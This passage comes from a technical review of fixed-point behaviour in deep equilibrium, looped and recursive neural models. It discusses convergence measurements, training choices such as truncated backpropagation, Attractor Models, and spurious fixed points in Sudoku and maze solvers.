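where Δ is the smallest separation between clusters, equal to 1 if they are perpendicular. With 1,024 tokens, β at 1 and γ at 0.3, the formula gives about 260 billion steps for a separation of 1 and about ten steps for a separation of 0.25. In a network of a few dozen layers, well-separated clusters would thus look permanent even though they aren't, and poorly separated ones might merge before the output.

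The theory's simplifications are probably a bigger obstacle to applying it to real transformers than their limited depth. A large cluster forms in a time proportional to the logarithm of $N$, which would fit into a few dozen layers if the constant is modest. But the theory applies the same map at every step, whereas a transformer has different learned weights in each layer. It also leaves out MLPs, which can push tokens apart again after attention has drawn them together.

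Full collapse would also make a language model useless, because positions with identical states receive identical predictions, and the next word usually differs between positions. Training must therefore keep the states somewhat distinct, but they could still partly cluster. Fernando and Guitchounts measured only the last token of each passage, so their results can't show whether they do.

### Shallow networks that match an equilibrium model

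An ordinary network that performs like an equilibrium model does not have to be approximating an equilibrium across its layers. *Deep Equilibrium Models are Almost Equivalent to Not-so-deep Explicit Models* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network with only a few layers can match an equilibrium model without iterating towards a fixed point.

Their equilibrium model has a state of $m$ numbers and random weight matrices $A$ and $B$:

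$$z^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,\phi(\sigma_a A z^* + \sigma_b B x).$$

$\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ set the scale of the weights. A large random matrix of this kind stretches vectors by a factor of at most about $2\sqrt{m}$, so if φ magnifies differences by at most a factor $L$, one pass multiplies distances by at most $2\sigma_a L$. Ling and colleagues require this to be below one, which makes the map a contraction.

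The comparison between networks uses two kernels, which are tables with one entry for each pair of inputs. Each entry of the conjugate kernel is the expected inner product of the two inputs' final states. Each entry of the neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to the weights, taken at the two inputs. For very wide networks, this second kernel determines how training by small gradient steps proceeds. The inputs come from a Gaussian mixture, meaning several bell-shaped clouds of points, and the numbers of dimensions and samples are both large and similar in size.

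Under these conditions, the conjugate kernel of the equilibrium model depends on φ and the scale of the weights only through four numbers. Ling and colleagues choose the nonlinear functions of a shallow ordinary network to give it the same four numbers, which makes the two kernels agree up to an error that vanishes as the data grow. They derive a similar result for the neural tangent kernel. In experiments, the matched networks performed about as well as the equilibrium models on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, none of which is a Gaussian mixture.

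The shallow networks don't need a solver, so in this setting the equilibrium has no advantage that a suitable nonlinearity couldn't provide. But the proof covers only wide, contracting networks whose weights are random or have moved little from their random initial values. The DEQ transformers of 2019 and 2021 became harder to solve during training, which suggests that their weights had moved well beyond this range.

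## Looped language models that settle without a solver

A looped language model applies the same block of layers several times. It therefore has a single update map, unlike an ordinary network, and researchers can test directly whether its state approaches a fixed point. The design doesn't require it to, because the model runs the block a chosen number of times and predicts from the last state, without using a solver or checking the residual. Most of the looped models that researchers examined in 2026 still came close to a fixed point, and experiments have begun to show which design and training choices cause this.

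### The looped design

In a typical looped model, the first layers run once and turn the text into vectors. A repeated block then updates a state several times, and the last layers run once and turn the final state into a prediction. With input injection, every pass through the block also receives the output of the first layers, and the state can start as random numbers.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four such models:

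| Model | Parameters | First, repeated and last layers | Typical passes in training | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5B | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1B | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes |
| Parcae | 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | yes |
| Ouro | 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no |

At 32 passes, Huginn applies 132 layers but stores the weights of only eight. The retrofitted model began as an ordinary trained Llama model, whose middle layers were then converted into a loop. The other three models were looped from the start of their training.

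### Distance to the state after 128 passes

Blayney and colleagues ran each model for 128 passes on 256 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. In each pass, they measured how far the state after each layer was from the state after the same layer in pass 128, which they treated as an approximate fixed point. The distance fell quickly and stayed small in Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

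The distance is zero at pass 128 by construction, so even a drifting state appears to settle there. Three of the models show evidence of settling because they were already close long before that pass. The change from one pass to the next is a worse guide, because it became small even in Ouro, which drifted. Ouro also ran for 32 times as many passes as in its training, compared with four times for Huginn, so its drift is weak evidence about how it behaves over the four passes it was built for.

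A repeated block with several layers has a separate fixed point after each of them. Suppose the block has two layers, $B_1(z) = 0.5z + 3$ and $B_2(z) = z - 2$. One full pass computes $0.5z + 1$, whose fixed point is 2. Starting from zero, the states are:

| Pass | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| Limit | 4 | 2 |

Once the block has settled, the state alternates between 4 and 2 forever, and each layer receives the same input on every pass. The general proof takes one step. If $B_2(B_1(z)) = z$, applying $B_1$ to both sides gives

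$$B_1\big(B_2(B_1(z))\big) = B_1(z),$$

so $B_1(z)$ is a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later. The argument works for any number of layers. These are fixed points of the loop, not of the layers: repeating layer 1 alone would lead to 6, and layer 2 alone has no fixed point.

Blayney and colleagues plotted the states of the retrofitted Llama and found that successive passes traced the same closed path. Comparing neighbouring layers, as is usual for ordinary networks, would show large steps on every pass, even though the model had settled.

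Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention weights change between passes by at most a constant times the change in its input, so attention settles along with the state. They also compared how widely each layer spreads its attention over the preceding text. For the retrofitted Llama, the profile of this spread over the first layers, one pass of the block and the last layers had a correlation of 0.89 with that of an ordinary Llama. For Parcae, the correlation with a version trained for a single pass was 0.81. Ouro's correlation with Llama was only 0.47, and Huginn's was −0.24. This suggests that in the first two models, each pass through the loop repeats roughly what the middle of an ordinary network does once.

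### Input injection and normalization

To separate the effect of design from that of training, Blayney and colleagues ran 12-layer networks with random weights. Without input injection, the networks were unstable under every normalization scheme they tried. With injection, the networks settled under most schemes but remained unstable under Ouro's. That scheme normalizes both the input and the output of each attention or MLP step before adding the result to the state. Ouro doesn't use injection, and adding it doesn't seem to be enough with this kind of normalization.

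One of the unstable designs, pre-norm without injection, looked convergent when judged by cosine similarity, but only because its state was growing without limit.

Part of the effect of injection follows from a formula that Parcae's developers use:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e).$$

Here $e$ is the injected input, $A$ controls how much of the old state carries over, and $R$ contains the nonlinear parts. Without injection, the whole state carries over, so $A$ is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is 1. With injection, many models stack the state and the input into one vector and multiply it by a learned matrix, and $A$ is the half of that matrix that acts on the state.

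If the state has $D$ entries and the entries of $A$ are random with standard deviation $\sigma$, the spectral radius of $A$ is close to $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ for large $D$. Xavier initialization, a common way of choosing the starting weights, gives $\sigma = \sqrt{2/(3D)}$ for a matrix of this shape, so the spectral radius is about 0.82. At the start of training, the influence of the model's old state therefore tends to fade.

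After training, the spectral radius of $A$ was 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in the retrofitted TinyLlama, 0.52 in the retrofitted OLMo-2, and 0.24 in Huginn. Huginn's value can't explain why it settles because, as Blayney and colleagues point out, the formula doesn't describe a model that normalizes the state itself inside the block, as Huginn does.

Even in the retrofitted models, a small spectral radius of $A$ doesn't guarantee that the state settles, because the Jacobian of the whole block also includes the derivative of $R$. For example, the state grows by 10% per pass if $A$ is 0.5 and $R$ is $0.6x$, but it settles if $A$ is 1 and $R$ is $-0.5x$.

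A controlled experiment gives better evidence that $A$ matters. Blayney and colleagues trained several versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which a single number $\rho$ replaced $A$. The number of passes varied during training, averaging 8 with a maximum of 16. With $\rho$ at 0.25, the state's size and the perplexity stayed steady far beyond 16 passes, but with $\rho$ at 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose outside the training range. One would expect this growth if every pass adds the same input $Be$ and nothing removes the earlier copies.

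A loop may not need input injection to work for more passes than it was trained on. In *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) looped two layers of a 170-million-parameter model that fills in masked words, without input injection. They trained it with a random number of passes between 1 and 12, and its predictions were still better at 24 passes than at 12. Better predictions don't show whether the state had settled or was still changing in a useful way.

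### Tokens settle at different depths

A looped model keeps one state for each token in a text, and these states don't all settle at the same time. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, count a token as converged once every later pass changes its state by less than 2%. They tested their own model, which has about 100 million parameters and Huginn's general layout, and was trained with a random number of passes that averaged five. Over 32 passes, 13,707 of 13,709 tokens converged. In a 64-pass run, the median token converged by pass 7.

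A token's position in the text correlated only weakly with how early it converged. The rank correlation was 0.14, and it ranged from −0.10 to 0.47 in individual sequences. Each token's exact fixed point depends on those of the tokens before it, but a token that attends only weakly to an earlier token can nearly converge while the earlier one is still changing.

Exact convergence takes much longer. In a stricter test on 304 passages of about 1,500 tokens, Huang and colleagues required every token's state to change by no more than 0.001% per pass for eight passes, followed by further checks. Within 1,024 passes, 191 passages met this standard, and the median among them was 114 passes. After the handful of passes such a model uses in practice, its state is only approximately at a fixed point.

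### How training affects settling

Full backpropagation through a loop computes how every pass affected the final error. Truncated backpropagation goes back through only the last few passes and treats the state before them as given. Developers use it to save memory, but Huang and colleagues found that it also changes where the state goes when the loop continues. They trained 100-million-parameter models with exactly five passes and then ran them for 64 on WikiText-103:

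| Gradient through | Starting state | Perplexity at 5 passes | Perplexity at 64 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 5 passes | random | 20.6 | 26.1 |
| last 2 passes | random | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| all 5 passes | zero | 20.8 | 26.1 |
| last 2 passes | zero | 23.0 | 23.3 |

The extra passes raised perplexity by over 25% in models trained with full backpropagation, but by at most 2% in models trained with truncated backpropagation. At the five passes used in training, however, the truncated models were 8% to 11% worse.

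Huang and colleagues' explanation is that full backpropagation can give each pass a different role, so that the answer is ready exactly at pass five. For example, if the target is 1, a map that adds 0.2 to its state gets from 0 to the target in five passes, but reaches 12.8 after 64. With truncation, the last two passes must produce a good prediction from whatever state they receive, which favours states that further passes leave unchanged. Truncation doesn't guarantee such states, because training could still arrive at the map that adds 0.2.

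Despite the rise in perplexity, the model trained with full backpropagation at five passes often has a fixed point. In the strict convergence test, it settled on 206 of the 304 passages, slightly more than the model trained with random depths. But its state at pass five was farther from the fixed point. When Huang and colleagues froze the earlier tokens at pass five instead of at their fixed points, the next token's final state shifted by 27% in this fixed-depth model and by 3.3% in the random-depth model. Training never tested the fixed-depth model's predictions at the fixed points it reaches.

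Varying the number of passes during training also brings the two states together, since training then can't fit the model's answer to one particular pass. With random depths, perplexity was slightly lower at 64 passes than at five, even with full backpropagation. In a 400-million-parameter model, it fell from 13.25 at five passes to 13.09 at 64. Truncation was therefore enough in these experiments, but it wasn't necessary. Huginn's developers used both methods, choosing the number of passes at random and backpropagating through only the last eight.

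Truncated backpropagation also depends on input injection. When Huang and colleagues removed the injection, the truncated model had a perplexity of 1,046 at five passes and 37,860 at 64. They suggest that the pressure towards an unchanging state erases the input, and later passes don't supply it again. Truncated backpropagation is more robust early in training than an endpoint gradient from the Neumann series. The endpoint gradient made training collapse at all five learning rates they tried.

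How the input is injected affects what the fixed point retains of it. Huang and colleagues found that in models with Parcae's injection, the carried-over state pointed partly in the same direction as the injected vector. This made the input 2.2 times its injected size at the fixed point in the smallest model and 3.4 times in the largest. Removing the part of the carried-over state that pointed in this direction, so that the input always entered at the same strength, lowered validation perplexity by 0.3% to 1.4%.

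### Reusing the final attention caches

Fixed points can also reduce the memory needed to generate text. To avoid repeating work, a language model stores vectors called keys and values for each earlier token, which attention uses when the model processes later tokens. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each layer on each pass. Huang and colleagues trained models with one first layer, two repeated layers and one last layer, so five passes through the repeated layers produce 12 sets.

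If the earlier tokens have reached their fixed points, the sets from different passes are nearly the same. One can then keep only the set from the final pass for each layer, four in all, and let later tokens read it on every pass. Huang and colleagues tested this on models with about 1.6 billion parameters:

| Number of passes in training | GSM8K accuracy, all 12 sets | GSM8K accuracy, final 4 sets |
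|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 50.6% | 21.2% |
| Random, average 5 | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Learned distribution, no spreading | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Learned distribution, with spreading | 50.3% | 47.9% |

In the last two rows, training adjusted how often each number of passes occurred, based on how well the model predicted at that depth. The final row adds an entropy term, which favors spreading training across depths. Without this term, training concentrated on a few depths, and accuracy fell more when the model reused its caches.

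During training, a token on its first pass reads earlier tokens that are also at an early stage. With reuse, it reads their final states on its first pass, which a model trained at a fixed depth has never encountered. A large drop can therefore come from states that haven't settled, from poor tolerance of this mismatch, or from both. The results are still consistent with the measurements of Blayney and colleagues. In an earlier experiment that Huang and colleagues cite, reuse barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but made Ouro's collapse.

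### Orbits and drift

Some states neither settle nor grow without limit. Huginn's developers reported "orbits", in which a token's state keeps circling, and "sliders", in which it keeps drifting in one direction. Blayney and colleagues searched for both in every token of the GSM8K test set. In Huginn, only about 0.02% of tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14% when the problem followed the long description of the assistant's personality that the developers had used for their plots of orbits. In the retrofitted Llama, the share rounded to zero.

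These percentages depend on a loose definition of settling. A token counted as settled if the cosine similarity between its state and its last state was at least 0.95 on at least 90% of the passes. That allows an angle of up to about 18 degrees, so a small orbit would count as a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact values vary considerably with such settings, although tokens that did not settle were rare under all the settings they tried.

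Even if only 0.02% of tokens kept moving, independently of each other, about 26% of 1,535-token passages would contain at least one. This may help explain why over a third of the passages failed Huang and colleagues' strict test in the random-depth model, though the two groups used different models and standards, and some of the passages may only have been slow to settle.

An apparent orbit can also be a slow approach to a fixed point. A pair of complex eigenvalues with absolute value 0.99 makes the state spiral inwards so slowly that 28% of the original displacement remains after 128 passes. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes it as an open problem whether the motion carries out part of the computation or is a remnant that delays settling after the useful work is over. It also cites evidence that looped models with the same design, training objective and performance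 can differ in whether they settle or keep moving within bounds.

### Whether looped models should have fixed points

Developers disagree about whether it is worth making looped models settle. Huang and colleagues describe two camps. One, which includes Ouro's developers, uses a small, fixed number of passes and does without fixed points. The other trains models to have fixed points and uses many more passes. *Solve the Loop* (2026), which belongs to the second camp, describes looped models as fixed-point computations that stop early. Its Attractor Models replace the fixed number of passes with a solver.

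The argument for a fixed number of passes is that all the training goes into the depth the model will use. With all caches available, the fixed-depth model of 1.6 billion parameters had a validation perplexity of 3.51, compared with 3.58 for random depths. The learned distribution removed most of this disadvantage, with a perplexity of 3.54 and nearly the same accuracy on GSM8K as the fixed-depth model. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small may not be reliable.

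In return, a model near its fixed point needs a third of the cache memory at five passes, and some of its training is faster. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on maths problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They halved the time needed to compute each update by reusing the final states saved while the model wrote its answers. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.6% to 61.7%, compared with 63.2% when they replayed every pass and backpropagated through all of them.

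Settling also makes it safer to run more passes than in training. Blayney and colleagues cite earlier results in which Ouro became less accurate when run beyond the number of passes used in training, whereas Huginn stayed level or improved. But once a state stops changing, further passes add nothing. With reused caches, the random-depth model of Huang and colleagues scored 47.6% on GSM8K at five passes, 50.1% at 16 and 51.2% at 32, so most of the gain came by the 16th pass. A problem that needs a long chain of distinct steps might require a state that keeps changing, and Blayney and colleagues leave open whether a stable limit helps or restricts reasoning.

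## Models trained to solve for their fixed point, and what remains without the solver

Looped language models usually stop before they reach the fixed point they are approaching. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) brings back a solver to reach it, but starts the solver from the output of an ordinary transformer instead of from zero. The resulting models, called Attractor Models, made almost the same predictions when the solver was removed after training on text. Related models that solve Sudokus and mazes do benefit from many iterations after training, and some of them settle on wrong answers.

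### A proposal and its refinement

An Attractor Model has two parts. The backbone, a transformer, processes the text once and produces a proposal $y_0$, with one vector per position. A much smaller transformer $f$, the attractor module, then refines the proposal. At 770 million parameters, the backbone has 35 layers and the module has two.

The solver, Anderson acceleration, starts at $y_0$ and searches for a state $y^*$ that satisfies

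$$y^* = f(y^* + y_0).$$

This model injects its input by adding $y_0$ at every step. The solver stops after 32 or 64 steps, or earlier if the residual falls below a set fraction of the state's length, which ranges from 0.015% to 0.03% depending on the model's size. To make a prediction, the model compares $y^*$ with the vector of every word in its vocabulary and turns the similarities into probabilities.

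The same vectors represent the input words, an arrangement known as tied embeddings. The proposal $y_0$ has the same format as the fixed point, so the same comparison shows what the model would predict without refinement. When a solver starts from zero, as in the 2019 models, its starting point gives no meaningful prediction.

The models with 140 and 370 million parameters train with the one-step gradient, which keeps only the first term of the Neumann series. The settings listed for the largest model specify a solver for the full backward equation.

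### Results on text

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad trained models of three sizes on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using between 11 and 62 billion tokens. They compared them with plain transformers and with Parcae, the looped model with input injection described above, which made eight passes on average. Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context, and CORE is a combined score over many language tasks:

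| Size | Model | Validation perplexity | Lambada perplexity | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | Transformer | 21.48 | 127.39 | 13.00 |
| 140M | Parcae | 19.06 | 80.64 | 14.04 |
| 140M | Attractor Model | 18.30 | 68.02 | 14.59 |
| 370M | Transformer | 15.79 | 40.77 | 17.46 |
| 370M | Parcae | 14.49 | 32.74 | 20.00 |
| 370M | Attractor Model | 14.03 | 27.14 | 20.24 |
| 770M | Transformer | 13.08 | 22.37 | 22.42 |
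| 770M | Parcae | 12.49 | 19.71 | 25.07 |
| 770M | Attractor Model | 12.09 | 15.21 | 26.83 |
| 1.3B | Transformer | 11.95 | 17.26 | 25.45 |

The Attractor Model scores best at all three sizes. Its validation perplexity is 3% to 4% lower than Parcae's, and it took 25% to 31% less computation to train. Its advantage over the plain transformer shrinks as the models get larger, from 14.8% to 7.6%. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad say that the 770M model outperforms a 1.3B transformer trained on twice as many tokens. It does on Lambada and CORE, but the larger transformer has lower validation perplexity.

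The paper describes all models of the same size as matched in parameters, but they differ in depth, most of all at the largest size, 770M. There the Attractor Model has 37 layers, while the transformer and Parcae have 18. All three use the same width, at which a standard layer has about 20 million weights, so the Attractor Model's layers hold about 730 million parameters and the plain transformer's only about 350 million. The rest of the transformer's parameters must be somewhere else, perhaps in extra embedding tables, which add parameters but need little computation. Some of the 770M Attractor Model's lead may therefore come from having twice as many distinct layers rather than from the solver.

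### The starting point matters most

Smaller experiments show more clearly which parts of the design matter. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad trained models with 60.3 million parameters on a billion tokens, including a DEQ in the style of 2019 with the same number of parameters. The last column gives the share of validation tokens for which the solver met its tolerance:

| Model | Perplexity | Average solver steps | Converged |
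|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ, separate output layer | 42.18 | 14.6 | not reported |
| DEQ, tied embeddings | 38.74 | 13.9 | not reported |
| Attractor Model | 34.05 | 8.4 | 99.7% |
| Attractor Model, solver starts at zero | 43.87 | 14.8 | 71.3% |
| Attractor Model, solver starts at random | 41.26 | 13.6 | 78.9% |
| Attractor Model, proposal only as the start | 51.92 | step limit | 12.4% |
| Attractor Model, proposal concatenated with the state | 36.81 | 11.2 | 88.6% |

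When the solver starts from zero, the Attractor Model is worse than either DEQ, so its advantage over them depends on starting from the proposal. An effect this large is surprising because, if the map had one fixed point and the solver always found it, the starting point would change the number of steps but not the answer. But with a zero start, the solver failed to converge for 29% of the tokens, so the model often predicted from a state that depended on where the solver started. The map may also have had several fixed points.

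The worst result comes from using the proposal as the starting state but not injecting it again. The fixed points then don't depend on the text, so training does little to make the model converge.

The choice of gradient hardly changed perplexity, which was 33.91 with the full implicit gradient, 34.02 with a three-step phantom gradient and 34.05 with the one-step gradient. The full gradient needed 4.8 times as much memory as the one-step gradient and took 2.7 times as long per training step. If the Jacobian at the fixed point is small, we would expect a small difference in perplexity, because the one-step gradient leaves out the Jacobian's powers.

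### Equilibrium internalization

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad then varied the number of solver steps in the language models without retraining them. With zero steps, the model decodes the proposal directly. At all three sizes, quality peaked after one step, and the result with zero steps was already at or near the converged value. For the 770M model, the first step made no visible difference. Parcae, by contrast, improved up to about eight passes. The 140M Attractor Model without its solver was at least as good as the 140M Parcae model with eight passes.

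They call this equilibrium internalization, meaning that the backbone learns during training to produce a state close to the one the solver would have found. The number of solver steps during training fits this explanation. It quickly fell to the minimum and stayed there in the Attractor Model, but kept growing in the DEQ they trained for comparison, as it had for Bai and colleagues. However, the minimum was a setting, six or eight steps in the larger models, so the step count can't show how close the backbone's proposal was to the solver's result. The test with zero steps is better evidence of that.

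They explain this by comparing the attractor module to a teacher whose answers keep changing. The training loss depends only on the prediction from $y^*$, but the gradient passes through $y^*$ to the proposal and changes the backbone too. They argue that when the backbone has more capacity than the module, the best solution is for the backbone to do all the prediction, so that $y_0$ and $y^*$ coincide.

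The loss doesn't require this, though. Suppose the state is a single number and the module computes

$$f(y + y_0) = 0.5(y + y_0) + c,$$

where $c$ is a learned constant. The fixed point is $y^* = y_0 + 2c$. If the correct output is 10, training can reach it with $y_0 = 10$ and $c = 0$, or with $y_0 = 6$ and $c = 2$. The loss is zero in both cases, but only in the first does the model still work without its solver. Internalization is thus an observation about which solution training found in these models, and the capacity argument doesn't prove that others will behave the same way.

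Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad make a related argument about stability. The implicit gradient contains the inverse of $I - J$, which grows without bound as an eigenvalue of $J$ approaches 1. They conclude that training can't leave the region where the loop contracts. But an eigenvalue can also leave that region through −1, where the corresponding eigenvalue of $I - J$ is 2 and doesn't make the inverse blow up. The two smaller models also used the one-step gradient, which doesn't contain the inverse. Starting from the proposal and injecting it at every step seem more likely reasons for their stability, since convergence dropped sharply without either one.

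If internalization holds, the solver is mainly a training device. At inference, the 770M model is close to a 35-layer transformer followed by an optional small correction, and running it for longer doesn't improve its answers. This is convenient for anyone who has to run the model, because the sequential iterations disappear. It also removes one of the advantages that Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad claim for the design, which is that the model can spend more computation on harder inputs. (An average over all tokens could still hide a few that need many steps.)

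We also can't tell how much the solver improved the backbone. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad note that the backbone alone beats the plain transformers in their comparison, but the backbone has more layers at every size (7 against 6 at 140M, 15 against 12 at 370M, and 35 against 18 at 770M). A natural control would be to train the same 35-layer backbone on the same text without an attractor module. If it reached the same perplexity, the simplest explanation would be that the module had learned to leave a good prediction unchanged. If it did worse, iteration during training would have improved the backbone in a way that lasted after the solver was removed.

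### Two recursive puzzle solvers

Sudokus and mazes seem to need more iteration than predicting the next word, which may not require much. Sudoku-Extreme is a set of very hard Sudokus, with 1,000 for training and about 423,000 for testing. Maze-Hard also has only 1,000 training examples, and the model has to mark a shortest path on a 30-by-30 grid. In both, an answer counts only if every cell is correct.

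Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) for such tasks in 2025. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes it as two small transformers with 27 million parameters in total, one updating a fast state and the other a slow state. In each round, the model updates the fast state twice and the slow state once, repeats this sequence, and then decodes an answer from the slow state. The next round starts from the resulting states, and the model runs for up to 16 rounds. Training scores the answer after every round but backpropagates only through the last two of that round's six updates.

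To justify this shortcut, Wang and colleagues assumed that both states had reached a fixed point by then, so that the one-step gradient applied. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that nothing guarantees this. The model has made only four updates by that point. Wang and colleagues showed that the residuals fall over time, but they used a longer loop than in their experiments, and the residuals still stayed well above zero.

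Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) doesn't need the assumption. A single two-layer network updates a reasoning state six times and then an answer state once. Each round repeats this cycle three times, and training backpropagates through all seven updates of the last cycle. TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudokus with 5 million parameters, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Training TRM with the one-step gradient instead reduced its score to 56.5%, eliminating most of the improvement.

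Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried to make the assumption true by replacing the recursion with a DEQ solver. Training slowed and the model generalized worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau takes this as evidence that reaching a fixed point isn't essential.

Iteration itself helps on these puzzles. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) trained an ordinary 42-block network with 106 million parameters on Sudoku-Extreme. It solved 93.8% of the training puzzles but only 2.6% of the test puzzles. A network with 5 million parameters that applied two blocks 21 times fitted the training puzzles about equally well and solved 32.6% of the test puzzles. Adding sixteen rounds and other features of TRM raised this to 84.8%. The ordinary network had enough capacity to memorize the training puzzles, but tying the weights made training much more likely to find a procedure that also works on new ones.

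### Attractor Models on the same puzzles

For the puzzles, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad kept TRM's rounds but used a solver to find the fixed point of each round's updates. There is no backbone. The solver starts from the state of the previous round, and the gradient is a phantom gradient, because they considered the one-step version too crude for so little data. The last row of the table shows TRM as Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, retrained it:

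| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27M | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM, with attention | 7M | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM, without attention | 5M (Sudoku), 19M (maze) | 87.4% | 0.0% |
| TRM, scaled up by Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad | 27M | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attractor Model | 7M | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Attractor Model | 27M | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| TRM, retrained by Glass and colleagues | 5M (Sudoku), 7M (maze) | 88.3% | 94.5% |

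At 7 million parameters, the Attractor Model scores far below TRM on both tasks. This agrees with Jolicoeur-Martineau's experience that a solver makes a small model worse. Only the results for the 27-million-parameter model suggest the opposite.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad emphasize that their model improves with size while TRM collapses. But their comparison leaves out the version of TRM without attention, which scored 87.4% on Sudoku. The 27M Attractor Model beats it by only four percentage points, with over five times as many parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau did find that a larger TRM generalizes worse, but its score fell only from 87.4% to 79.5% when its parameters doubled to 10 million. TRM's score of zero on both tasks at 27 million parameters looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the design, though a single result isn't enough to be sure.

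The maze results are also affected by wrong answers in TRM's training data, which included rotated and mirrored copies of each maze with the marked path transformed in the same way. A maze can have several shortest paths, but only the one that a particular search program would return counts as correct. A mirrored path often violates that program's rule for ties, so many of the copies were marked with the wrong path. After Glass and colleagues recomputed the paths, TRM reached 94.5%, slightly above the Attractor Model, which has four times as many parameters. The Attractor Model might also improve with corrected data, since its developers followed TRM's training procedure.

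Glass and colleagues didn't retrain an Attractor Model, but their results for related models are a reason to be careful with published scores. One fixed-point model with a reported 94.2% on Sudoku-Extreme reached only 71.1% when they ran its developers' code, though they trained it for less time and allowed about a hundredth of the computation per test puzzle. Scores also depend on the choice of training checkpoint. TRM's 88.3% comes from its best checkpoint, which Glass and colleagues selected using part of the test set, while its final weights averaged 77.3%.

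Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also compare their model with general language models. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini-high all score 0% on both tasks. These models date from early 2025, more than a year before the paper, so the comparison doesn't show how later general models would perform. The comparison is also uneven because the small networks trained on a thousand puzzles of exactly the kind in the test and can do nothing else.

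### Wrong answers that are stable

A solver checks only whether the state has stopped changing, so it can stop at a wrong answer. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls stable states that decode to an incorrect solution "spurious fixed points". The puzzle version of the Attractor Model cannot leave one, because each round solves the same equation starting from the state that the last round found. If that state is already a fixed point, every later round with the same weights returns it unchanged.

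Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found such states in HRM. The average error over many puzzles declined steadily from round to round, but on a single puzzle the error usually stayed level until it dropped to zero within a round or two, or it never dropped. In some of the failures, the state had converged to a fixed point with a wrong answer.

In a two-dimensional slice of the state space for one puzzle, a correct and an incorrect state each attracted the starting states closest to it, with a sharp boundary between the two regions. The model reached the solution in one or two rounds when it started near the correct state, but when it started near the incorrect one, it stayed there for many rounds or forever.

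Ren and Liu also counted how often a digit was repeated in a row, column or box of the decoded grid. This count had a shallow local minimum at the incorrect state. Between there and the correct state, it rose slightly and then fell to zero. They suspect that the updates implicitly reduce some quantity like this count, but say it would be premature to claim that HRM runs an optimization algorithm on it.

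A state that the model eventually leaves can't be an exact attracting fixed point, because plain iteration never leaves one. The map $\tanh(2z + x)$ shows one way a state can stay nearly still for many passes and then move away. For small $x$ it has a negative and a positive attracting fixed point, with a repelling one between them. As $x$ increases, the negative and repelling points move together. They meet at $z \approx -0.71$ when $x \approx 0.533$ and disappear for larger $x$. But at $x = 0.54$ the state still moves very slowly near where they met. A state that starts at −1 spends about 30 passes between −0.8 and −0.6, turns positive at pass 42 and quickly reaches the remaining fixed point. HRM's plateaus may have a similar cause, although Ren and Liu didn't test this.

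*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) proves that fixed points can vanish in this way in networks trained to solve four-by-four Sudokus. Gradually changing the vector that represents the puzzle, while holding the weights constant, made an incorrect attracting fixed point collide with a repelling one and disappear. The paper contains 51 computer-assisted proofs of such collisions, in separately trained networks. The proofs cover only the neighbourhood of the collision, so they don't guarantee that the network then reaches the correct solution.

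HRM can also have the opposite problem: a correct answer isn't always stable. Ren and Liu gave it completed Sudokus with one row or one cell removed, and HRM reached and kept the correct answer on only about 75% of them. On some it found the solution in an early round and then changed it, and on others it never filled in the one missing cell correctly. On hard puzzles, it kept the solution once it had found it. Ren and Liu attribute the failures to training only on hard puzzles, which gave the model few nearly finished grids from which to learn to leave an answer alone. Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles removed the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

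To correct wrong fixed points, Ren and Liu gave the model more attempts. Exchanging the digits of a Sudoku produces an equivalent puzzle that is a different input for HRM. Running the original model on nine such versions and taking a majority vote among the runs that halted raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. A vote among ten checkpoints from one training run gave 64.2%. Combining both with the partly solved training puzzles gave 96.9%. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning, since it improves so much with extra attempts. The gain shows that the outcome depends heavily on the starting conditions, but a method that reasons step by step could also get stuck and benefit from a restart.

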